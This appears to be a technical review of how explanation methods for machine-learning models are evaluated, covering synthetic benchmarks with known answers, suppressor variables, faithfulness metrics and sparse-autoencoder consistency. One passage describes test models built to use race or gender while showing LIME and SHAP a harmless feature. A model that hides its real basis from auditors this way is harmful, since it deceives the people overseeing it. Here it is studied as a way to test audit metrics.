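
Three external metrics compare an explanation with these pixels, and 1 is the best score on each. Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on correct pixels. Precision is the fraction of the n highest-scoring pixels that are correct, where n is the number of correct pixels. The score based on earth mover's distance measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shape. A highlight one pixel off lowers this score only slightly, but the other two metrics count it as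 completely wrong. A model may use only part of a shape, and importance mass accuracy doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving out the rest.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on a linear model, a fully connected neural network and a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for local patterns. The methods included LIME, several versions of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The models' average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%, depending on the task and the background. For comparison, they included four "explanations" that ignore the model: two edge filters, random numbers and the image itself.

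No method was best in every test. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, a simple edge filter, beat nearly all the explanation methods in both the moving-shapes and XOR tasks. The benchmark paper advises some caution about the moving-shapes result, because the shapes had to be very visible for the models to learn the task, and this probably helped the filter. The filter's success still counts against the methods it beat, because they had access to the model and it didn't.

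Most methods also did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Importance mass accuracy dropped most clearly for moving shapes, but the weight of the shapes in the image also fell in that task, from 0.575 to 0.375, so the background may not account for the whole drop. In the XOR task the weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds.

Explanations also differed between models of similar accuracy. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, but explanations of the convolutional network generally matched the shapes better. The methods may have failed on the fully connected network, or that network may have used more of the background. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because its known answer describes the data, not what the network used.

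*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website that turns the benchmark into a public competition. Researchers download the training data and a trained model, then submit the code of their explanation method. The site runs the code on test images whose answers it keeps hidden and posts the three scores on a leaderboard. The team also planned to include brain scans with artificial lesions.

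### A feature that is useful but uninformative

XAI-TRIS attributes the drop on smoothed backgrounds to suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example with two features, *x*₁ = signal + noise and *x*₂ = noise. The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the signal exactly.

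Let the signal and the noise each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. There are four equally likely cases:

| Signal | Noise | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model given only *x*₂ predicts the signal correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. A model given only *x*₁ is always right when *x*₁ is 2 or −2 and right half the time when *x*₁ is 0, so its overall accuracy is 75%. A model given both is always right.

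If SHAP fills in missing features with their averages, which are zero here, it gives *x*₁ an attribution of 0 and *x*₂ an attribution of +1 in the second row. All of the attribution goes to *x*₂, which carries no information about the signal. This correctly describes the arithmetic, because *x*₁ is at its average and subtracting −1 produces the output of 1.

Smoothed backgrounds create the same situation in XAI-TRIS. A pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same noise as a pixel inside it, so a model can use the outside pixel to remove noise from the inside one. The benchmark counts any importance assigned to the outside pixel as an error.

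Later work supports this account of the drop. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (*The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, 2026) re-ran a version of XAI-TRIS with 8 × 8 images. They applied five transformations that remove or reduce the correlations between pixels, then trained new models on the transformed images. The three best transformations brought average scores for smoothed backgrounds nearly back to the level for independent noise, though the gains varied between methods and models. Because the transformation comes before training, this approach can't be used to explain an existing model.

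Gjølbye and colleagues instead correct the explanation afterwards. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and replaces each weight with a measure of how strongly the feature varies with the approximation's output. In the example above, the output equals the signal, which has a covariance of 1 with *x*₁ and 0 with *x*₂, so *x*₂ disappears from the explanation.

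On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving-shapes tasks, except that edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smoothed noise. On brain scans with artificial lesions, it did worse than gradient methods when the scores included every region. It put about 3% of its importance on the lesions, compared with about 11% for Integrated Gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance. They also tuned the methods' settings on separate images with known answers, which someone explaining a real model would not have.

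### Should a correct explanation include the suppressor?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target, at least for most of the purposes people have in mind. They call this the statistical association property. LIME, SHAP, gradients and Integrated Gradients all lack it.

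In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A doctor who sees "age" marked as important could wrongly conclude that older people are more at risk. Similarly, a hiring model may use an applicant's sex to cancel the effect of sex on another feature, and an attribution for sex doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or correcting for that effect.

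Haufe and colleagues question whether a model like *x*₁ − *x*₂ "uses" *x*₂, because its output is statistically independent of *x*₂. If the noise changes, both features change by the same amount and the output stays the same.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. If someone edits only *x*₂ in the data file, the output changes. If the sensor that measures *x*₂ breaks and always reads zero, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. An engineer told that only *x*₁ mattered might have removed that sensor to save money.

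The two sides disagree about whether to consider a change in the world, which affects both features, or a change in the input, which affects only *x*₂. Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in more than one sense, and mention a developer who wants to find all the features a model uses in order to drop the rest. For that developer, leaving out *x*₂ would be a mistake. A single importance score can't meet both needs. The statement "the model subtracts *x*₂ to remove noise from *x*₁" would meet both, but feature attribution can't express it.

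Testing one feature at a time is also a problem for the association view. In the XOR task, the T and the L are each equally likely to be added or subtracted in both classes, so no pixel of either shape is associated with the class by itself. Under a strict reading of the property, a correct explanation would be blank. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting features that are related to the class by construction, so whether an explanation counts as correct depends on how the data were generated as well as on association.

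*cc-Shapley* (2026) makes that dependence explicit by defining a suppressor causally, as a feature connected to the target through a collider, which is a variable that two others both influence. Here *x*₁ is the collider, since the signal and the noise both affect it. Applying this definition requires knowing the causal structure, which a benchmark builder knows but most users of explanation methods do not.

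The dispute also affects internal metrics. Removing *x*₂ makes the model worse, so faithfulness metrics that work by removing features give a higher score to methods that name it. The higher score is deserved under the model-based view, but under the association view it rewards a false explanation. Haufe and colleagues note that the metrics share this limitation with the methods they are supposed to check. Removal can mislead even under the model-based view. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that outputs yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly treats that feature as useless.

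### One answer for many models

In January 2026, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues objected from the model-based side to benchmarks that have one fixed answer for each input. Their paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), considers Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. Explanations could help people choose between such models, for example by revealing which one uses race. But these benchmarks reward an explanation method for giving the same explanation whichever model it is explaining.

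The edge filter in XAI-TRIS illustrates this objection well, since it scores well without using the model at all. The objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues' random-label construction, because every accurate model has to rely on the planted region. But even there, because the region is fixed, the test can't show whether a method detects differences in how two models use it.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two linear models, one with weights 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Six common external metrics give any explanation the same score for both models because they compare only the order or the signs of the features with those of the correct weights. This example is weaker than the general argument because the correct answer does change with the model, and a metric that compared the actual numbers would detect the difference.

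Their alternative, AXE, does not need a known correct explanation for comparison. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds other data points with similar values on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the original point. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models whose correct explanations they knew. Each model used race or gender to make decisions on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, so that those methods would attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. They wrote competing explanations by hand and checked whether each metric ranked the true one higher. AXE did so in all ten combinations of dataset and model, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 for the true explanation and 0.680 to 0.765 for the false ones that the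 attack was meant to produce. Two metrics based on changing the inputs failed in three and seven of the ten combinations.

This is direct evidence that one internal metric, AXE, can identify correct explanations where others fail, but the test suited AXE. The attack changes the model's behaviour on artificial inputs, and AXE uses only real ones. The true explanation was also a single feature that fully determined the output.

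AXE is less reliable when features are correlated, because it measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If a loan model uses only postcode, and postcode is strongly correlated with income, an explanation that names income could score almost as well as the correct one. In the suppressor example, neighbours chosen by *x*₁ predict the output correctly 75% of the time, and neighbours chosen by *x*₂ only 50%. If an explanation can name only one feature, AXE therefore scores *x*₁ higher on average, even though the model gives both features weights of the same size.

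## Models built by hand so that their workings are known

Designing the data limits what a model can learn but doesn't determine what it learns in training. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a dataset of just two images. One had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the center and another at the lower right edge. The known answer included both objects in each image, and the trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two copies, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified all the edge objects correctly but only half of the central ones, which is chance. An explanation method that correctly ignored the central objects would have been penalized for leaving them out.

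Two images are an extreme case. Zhou and colleagues' random labels guarantee that an accurate model uses the planted region, but not that it uses all of it. Zhang and colleagues remove that doubt by setting the network's weights themselves instead of training it.

### A network that counts colors

The main test images have four patches, each with its own color, on a dark grey background whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The network has to name the color with the most pixels.

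The network consists of simple units that add up weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Writing [*z*] for that operation, two layers of units can check whether a whole number *x* is greater than *i*:

*G*ᵢ(*x*) = [[*x* − *i*] − [*x* − *i* − 1]].

This gives 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 if it isn't. To check whether *x* equals 5, the network computes [*G*₄(*x*) − *G*₅(*x*)]. For *x* = 4 this is 0 − 0 = 0, for *x* = 5 it is 1 − 0 = 1, and for *x* = 6 it is 1 − 1 = 0.

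A pixel has the target color if its red, green and blue values all match. The network adds the results of the three comparisons and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 for a full match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels to get each color's score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Given this design, the correct attribution is +1 for every pixel of the winning color and 0 for every background pixel. Pixels of any other patch color get −1 because they raise a competing score.

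Zhang and colleagues scale each method's attributions to between −1 and 1. Precision is the share of attribution on correct pixels, as in Zhou and colleagues' heatmap score. Recall is the attribution on correct pixels divided by the number of correct pixels. They combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and count any score below 0.5 as a failure, so a method with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 fails with an F1 of 0.45. A failure shows that the method is not faithful for every network, but passing on one network doesn't show how the method does on others.

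Several results depended on settings that someone explaining a real model would have to guess. Integrated Gradients failed with its usual baseline, a black image, but passed with the true background color, although the two look almost the same. So did occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. LIME, which groups pixels into segments before scoring them, failed with one standard segmentation algorithm, scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with another, and did better with Segment Anything, a newer model that outlines objects.

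DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the colored pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the scoring ignored signs but failed when the scoring treated positive and negative pixels separately. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline, which may have caused some of the sign errors.

### Why removing pixels can mislead

Because the correct attributions are known, the same network can also test internal metrics. Three common ones remove pixels and watch the output:

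- **Deletion** removes pixels in order of their importance according to the explanation. The prediction should collapse quickly.
- **Insertion** adds pixels to a blank image, and the prediction should recover quickly.
- **Sensitivity-N** removes random sets of *N* pixels and checks whether the change in output goes with the sum of their attributions.

Testers "remove" a pixel from an image by replacing its color, usually with black. The edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, and trained networks can respond unpredictably to such images. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by adding units that stay at zero for the four patch colors and the background but switch on for any other color, including black. These units feed into the counting layers through random weights and have no effect on normal images.

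Suppose an invented image has 100 red pixels and 90 blue ones. Turning a background pixel black should change nothing, but the extra units might lower the red score by 8. Turning two black would then lower red to 84, below blue's 90, and the metric would count the background as decisive.

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each metric and by the known answer, then computed the rank correlation between the two orders. Their reported correlations do not match the rankings in their appendix, so the table also gives values recomputed from those rankings.

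| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unfamiliar colors: reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Reacts to unfamiliar colors: recomputed | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Simplified network: reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Simplified network: recomputed | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Black-and-white network: reported | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With either set of figures, all three metrics agree less with the known answer when the network reacts to unfamiliar colors. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the mechanism follows directly from how the first network is built. The two networks' rankings aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only pixels of the winning color as correct, while the second counts pixels of all the patch colors. The simplified network's color detector also still responds to unfamiliar colors, according to the appendix, although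 the main text describes that network as free of the problem. Finally, eight methods are few for a rank correlation.

The black-and-white network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. Replacing a removed pixel with black therefore uses a color the network normally receives. Removing 30 white pixels at once would leave the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the metrics to compare the output before and after removing each single pixel. The output changes exactly when the pixel was white, which is also the known answer, so near-perfect agreement is expected. Removal works when the replacement is neutral and the tester can isolate each pixel's effect, but someone testing a trained model can seldom be sure of either condition.

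In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) had already warned that removal metrics query the model on combinations of features that rarely occur. One remedy they discuss is to retrain the model without the removed features. Retraining takes a lot of computation and can mislead when features are correlated, because the new model can use a similar feature in place of the removed one. It also produces a different model from the one the explanation described.

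### One behaviour at a time

Programmers use unit tests to check one small function of a program at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, June 2025) applies this idea to explanation methods. Most of its tests pair an artificial dataset with a small hand-built network that has a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another.

Lee and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually suggests a lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model outputs 2*x* when *c* = 0 and 0 when *c* = 1. For *x* = 3 and *c* = 1, the output is 0. Lee and colleagues first measure the contribution of *x* with the cancellation switched off, which gives 6 − 0 = 6. They then measure the effect of switching it on, which gives 0 − 6 = −6. The expected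 attributions are therefore +6 for *x* and −6 for *c*.

A single unit that computes [2*x* − 100*c*] behaves this way for *x* between 0 and 50. Three methods would explain it as follows:

| Method | *x* | *c* | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0 | The sum inside the brackets is −94, so small changes to *x* or *c* leave the output at 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | The sum stays negative all the way from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1) |
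| Shapley value | +3 | −3 | *x* adds 6 if it comes first and 0 if second; *c* adds 0 if first and −6 if second |

The mean squared error is 36 for the two gradient methods and 9 for the Shapley value.

Knowing all of a network's weights does not settle how to divide its output among the features, so the expected answer is only one of several defensible ones. That answer comes from adding *x* first and *c* second. The reverse order gives both an attribution of 0, as the gradient methods do, and the Shapley value averages the two orders. For interactions, where a category changes the weight of a number, Lee and colleagues use the reverse order. They switch the category while the number is zero, so the category always gets an attribution of 0, even if it doubles the output. An exact Shapley calculation would be marked wrong.

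Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Each cell below gives the average score for the hand-built network, then for the trained ones. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Abrupt gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.00 / 0.35 | 1.9 / 17.5 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.90 / 0.95 | 1.9 / 96.6 |
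| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.00 / 0.35 | 1.9 / 17.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.00 / 0.30 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.8 / 1.0 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 2.0 / 55.2 |

Every method can explain a weighted sum. In the "meaningful zero" test, a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero would affect a prediction about a patient. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it always gives a feature with a value of zero an attribution of zero. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on the cancellation test reflects how well each approximates them.

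The last column shows an internal metric, which doesn't use a known answer. It measures the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. The test uses functions like [*x* − 100], whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at *x* = 100. A gradient method that reproduces this jump correctly scores worse than one that smooths it over.

Testing against known answers also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline, should give these features an attribution of zero, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalising step in the wrong place, and moving it brought the error to zero. Repeating the calculation would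 not have revealed the fault, because the faulty code returns the same numbers every time.

### Explanations that reproduce the output

Many internal metrics give an explanation a higher score if it reproduces the model's output. In September 2026 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argued that reproducing the output does not show that an explanation is correct, because conflicting explanations can do it equally well. They did not test any internal metric, but another study from the same month contains a simple proof of their point.

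Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn explanations into predictors and check how well these reproduce the model's predictions on new data. They warn against using a predictor that relies only on the total of SHAP's attributions, which always equals the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Suppose the average predicted house price is $400,000 and one house is predicted at $500,000. SHAP might attribute $80,000 of the difference to size and $20,000 to location. A fabricated explanation could attribute all $100,000 to the color of the front door, and the predictor would work equally well with it.

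For their own metric, they plot SHAP's attributions for each feature against that feature's values and average them in 20 groups to get a curve. To predict the price of a new house, they read each curve at the house's value for that feature and add the results. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that this sum reproduces. The front-door explanation would now score badly, because door color is a poor guide to the predicted price.

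Selbæk and Hammer applied the metric to four explanation methods, using 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Accumulated local effects (0.713) and partial dependence (0.702), which both produce a curve for each feature directly, scored in between.

One of Selbæk and Hammer's controls used no explanation method and drew the curves from the model's own predictions, for example the average predicted price at each house size. With a fitted weight for each curve, this control scored 0.781, compared with 0.805 to 0.823 for SHAP and the two curve methods. They reasonably conclude that the explanations contribute something beyond the curve-drawing step. But the control also shows that R² shares AXE's weakness with correlated features, since a high score does not require separating the features a model uses from those that merely correlate with them.

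### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer then tested their own metric and five established ones. They damaged each explanation by adding random noise to its curves, or by shuffling each curve's values so that effects were paired with the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score. Chance is 0.5, and noise is measured in multiples of each curve's variation.

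| Metric | What it rewards | Noise 0.5 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Resetting features changes the output in line with their attributions | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | The curves reproduce the model | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | Attributions predict how small input changes affect the output | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
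| Sparseness | A few features get most of the attribution | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | As for sparseness, with another formula | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the intact one. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that it mostly depends on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity gave damaged explanations better scores throughout, because noise tends to inflate a few features, which makes the explanation look more focused. Neither metric was designed to measure faithfulness, but a reader who sees them listed beside faithfulness metrics could take a good score as a sign of accuracy.

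The top three metrics deserve less confidence than their scores suggest. The experiment has a known ranking of explanations, but the intact explanation at the top may itself be wrong. Max-sensitivity detects noise because noise makes the curves jagged. Turning every curve upside down would give each effect the wrong sign, but max-sensitivity would not change, because the explanations would still differ by exactly as much between similar inputs.

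The metrics that detect damage also rank undamaged explanations differently. Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four explanation methods by each metric for each combination of dataset, model and data split. The average rank correlation between their R² and max-sensitivity was only 0.035, although both rated the intact explanation as better about 96% of the time. The average rank correlation between R² and faithfulness correlation was 0.452. A metric can therefore reliably detect a damaged explanation and still be a poor guide to which of two intact ones is correct.

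### Are hand-built networks too artificial?

Training is unlikely to produce a network like the color counter. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their benchmark as a sanity check. They argue that a method that fails in a simple, controlled setting can't be relied on elsewhere.

The cancellation results weaken that argument. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on the trained ones, where it narrowly beat Shapley sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The hand-built network shows why the method can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

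The trained networks aren't conclusive evidence either, because they learned the cancellation rule imperfectly. Their mean squared prediction error was 0.160, so the correct attributions for these networks may differ from the designed ones. Lee and colleagues reply that only a hand-built model is guaranteed to behave as intended.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the correct answer from a trained model. Their main data are silhouettes of cartoon birds with removable parts such as wings and beaks. The approach comes from an earlier benchmark whose training images include birds with missing parts, so that removing a wing does not create an unfamiliar image. The researchers score each explanation method by the overlap between the true and estimated importance of each part, where 1 is perfect. The best methods reached only 0.38 on the silhouettes. RISE, which hides random parts of the input,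 did best on time series made from the birds' outlines, with 0.52.

On a simple table with three features, the plain gradient scored 0.98 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. This gap is largely due to how the benchmark defines the correct answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in output, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients instead explains the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for an input of all zeros. If the benchmark set each feature to zero, the correct answers would change, and the ranking of the methods might too.

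## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic features

Most of the tests so far concern methods that explain a model's output in terms of its input. A sparse autoencoder explains a model's internal activity as a sum of dictionary features. Checking this explanation against a known answer requires the true list of features behind the activity, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers therefore invent a dictionary, generate artificial activity from it without using a model, train autoencoders on that activity and compare the learned dictionaries with the invented one.

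These experiments are an unusually direct test of the link between consistency and correctness, because the same formula can measure how well two training runs agree with each other and how well each agrees with the true features.

### Making activity from a known dictionary

The activity at one point in a network is a list of numbers. Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, and that the activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

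Suppose activity consists of two numbers, and an invented dictionary places "French" at (1, 0), "question" at (0, 1) and "legal" at (0.6, 0.8). A French legal text with French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1 produces 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The autoencoder receives only this sum, which a French question could also produce, with French at strength 2.6 and question at strength 0.8. When there are more features than numbers, as here, the features are said to be in superposition. The autoencoder can separate them only by using the pattern over many texts. For instance, if most texts have a single feature, their activity falls along the three true directions.

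An autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates which dictionary features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. Training adjusts both so that a few active features reproduce the original activity. The usual internal metric is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The standard design adds a penalty for their total strength, while TopK keeps the *k* strongest and sets the rest to zero.

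### The mean correlation coefficient

In May 2025 Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that researchers should make agreement between training runs a main criterion for judging autoencoders. They measure it with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For two dictionaries *A* and *B*,

MCC(*A*, *B*) = (1/*n*) × max Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)|,

where *n* is the size of the smaller dictionary, the sum runs over *n* pairs, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing each feature with at most one feature from the other dictionary. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Taking its absolute value means that opposite directions also count as a match. The pairing step is necessary because a training run puts its features in no particular order.

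Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a training run learns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The absolute cosines are:

| | True (1, 0) | True (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Learned (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The best pairing uses the two values of 0.8, so the MCC is 0.8. If a second run learns the same two directions in reverse order, the MCC between the runs is 1.

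Song and colleagues call the score between two runs PW-MCC (pairwise) and the score against the true dictionary GT-MCC (ground truth). PW-MCC measures consistency and can be computed for a real model, but GT-MCC requires a known dictionary. In this example, the two runs have a perfect PW-MCC even though both are wrong.

### Dictionaries of the right size

In their first experiment, Song and colleagues used 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space as the true features. They generated 50,000 examples, each with three active features, and trained autoencoders with 16 dictionary features from five random starts. TopK reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, and the standard design reached 0.63. For both designs, PW-MCC rose with GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value. They conclude that agreement between runs is a reliable stand-in for recovery of the true features.

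The standard design's score is little better than chance. Random directions in only eight dimensions are often fairly close to one another, and by a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 would have an MCC of about 0.6. The experiment therefore shows that PW-MCC can distinguish this design from one that recovers nearly all the features, but not that it can rank two moderately good autoencoders.

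Geometry guarantees that runs that recover the whole dictionary accurately will agree with each other, but agreement between runs doesn't imply that they are accurate. If two runs each learn a feature that has a cosine of 0.97 with the same true feature, both learned features are about 14 degrees from it. They are therefore at most about 28 degrees apart, and their cosine with each other is at least 0.88.

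Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse sums to argue the reverse. Suppose every example combines at most *k* features, and the dictionary never produces the same activity from two different combinations of that size. With a suitable set of examples, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and reproduce the activity perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. The true dictionary meets these requirements, so any runs that also meet them agree with each other because they have all recovered it.

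The theorem requires *k* × *C*² examples, where *C* is the number of ways to choose *k* features from the dictionary. For 16 features and *k* = 3, *C* is 560, so the theorem requires 940,800 examples. TopK succeeded with 50,000, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But for a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size that Song and colleagues train on a real language model, even *k* = 3 would require more than 10²⁴ examples. Real autoencoders also don't reproduce activity perfectly, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

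### Dictionaries that are too large or too small

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a real dictionary will almost never be the right size. Song and colleagues tested TopK with mismatched sizes:

| Dictionary | True features | Learned features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

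When the dictionary is too large, several learned features can end up close to the same true feature, and which true features get these extra copies varies between runs. The gap between GT-MCC and PW-MCC also widens because GT-MCC averages over only the 80 best pairs, whereas PW-MCC averages over all 160 features. If 80 pairs matched at 0.95 and the other 80 at 0.59, PW-MCC would be 0.77.

An engineer who selected dictionaries by agreement would rate this one poorly, even though it contains nearly every true feature. Its low agreement is still a good reason to be cautious about any single learned feature, because half the dictionary is surplus and there is no label showing which half.

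A dictionary that is too small can't represent every true feature, so each run learns a different selection or blend of them, and both scores fall. The recovery score, GT-MCC, falls less, partly because it compares each learned feature with more candidates. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with activity made up of 20 numbers and got 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement. By a rough calculation, 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 true features and about 0.53 against another 80 random directions. Much of the difference between the two scores would therefore appear even if the learned features were random.

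Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC, and these experiments were consistent with that. But the gap ranged from almost zero to 0.18, depending on the relative size of the two dictionaries. A PW-MCC of 0.77 on a real model could come from an oversized but nearly complete dictionary, or from a mediocre one of the right size. Agreement is most useful for comparing autoencoders of the same size trained on the same activity.

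Even then, consistency (PW-MCC) can change with almost no change in recovery (GT-MCC). Song and colleagues kept the numbers of learned and true features at 80 and 800, but divided the true features into groups and drew all of each example's features from one group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, PW-MCC rose steadily from 0.621 to 0.665, while GT-MCC stayed between 0.740 and 0.747. The effect is small, and each condition had only three runs, but someone who measured only PW-MCC would have reported an improvement.

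### Can training runs agree on the wrong features?

Comparing runs with different random starts is a good way to expose errors that come from chance, because those errors vary from run to run. It can't expose an error that the data or the training objective causes in every run.

Setting the number of active features too low seems to cause such an error. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on artificial activity with an average of 11 active features. An autoencoder trained to use 11 learned the true features exactly, and one trained to use 18 still learned many of them. With only 5, every learned feature was affected, because the autoencoder combined features that tend to occur together. If "doctor" and "hospital" usually appear in the same texts, for example, one blended feature can cover both and free up a slot. The correlations that cause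 this blending are in the data, which is the same in every run, so different runs would probably learn the same blends. This is an inference, and measuring PW-MCC in this setting would show whether it is correct.

The training objective can also favor a wrong answer. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that for certain arrangements of overlapping features, a dictionary with exactly the right directions is an optimal solution, yet the encoder can still get the strengths wrong. In one example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, leaving activity of (0.5, 0.2), from which the encoder calculates strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It makes the first feature the strongest instead of the second, and it misses the third.

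Any two runs that reach this solution have a PW-MCC and a GT-MCC of 1, because MCC compares only directions. Both runs would still give the wrong explanation of this input. Cui and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the features are so rare that hardly any two are active together.

Evidence from real models is mixed on which designs learn features that agree most across runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred across random starts, and that TopK was less stable than the standard design. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found TopK less stable on GPT-2, a small language model. They count a feature as recurring in another run if that run has a feature whose cosine similarity to it is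 at least 0.7. A feature is stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

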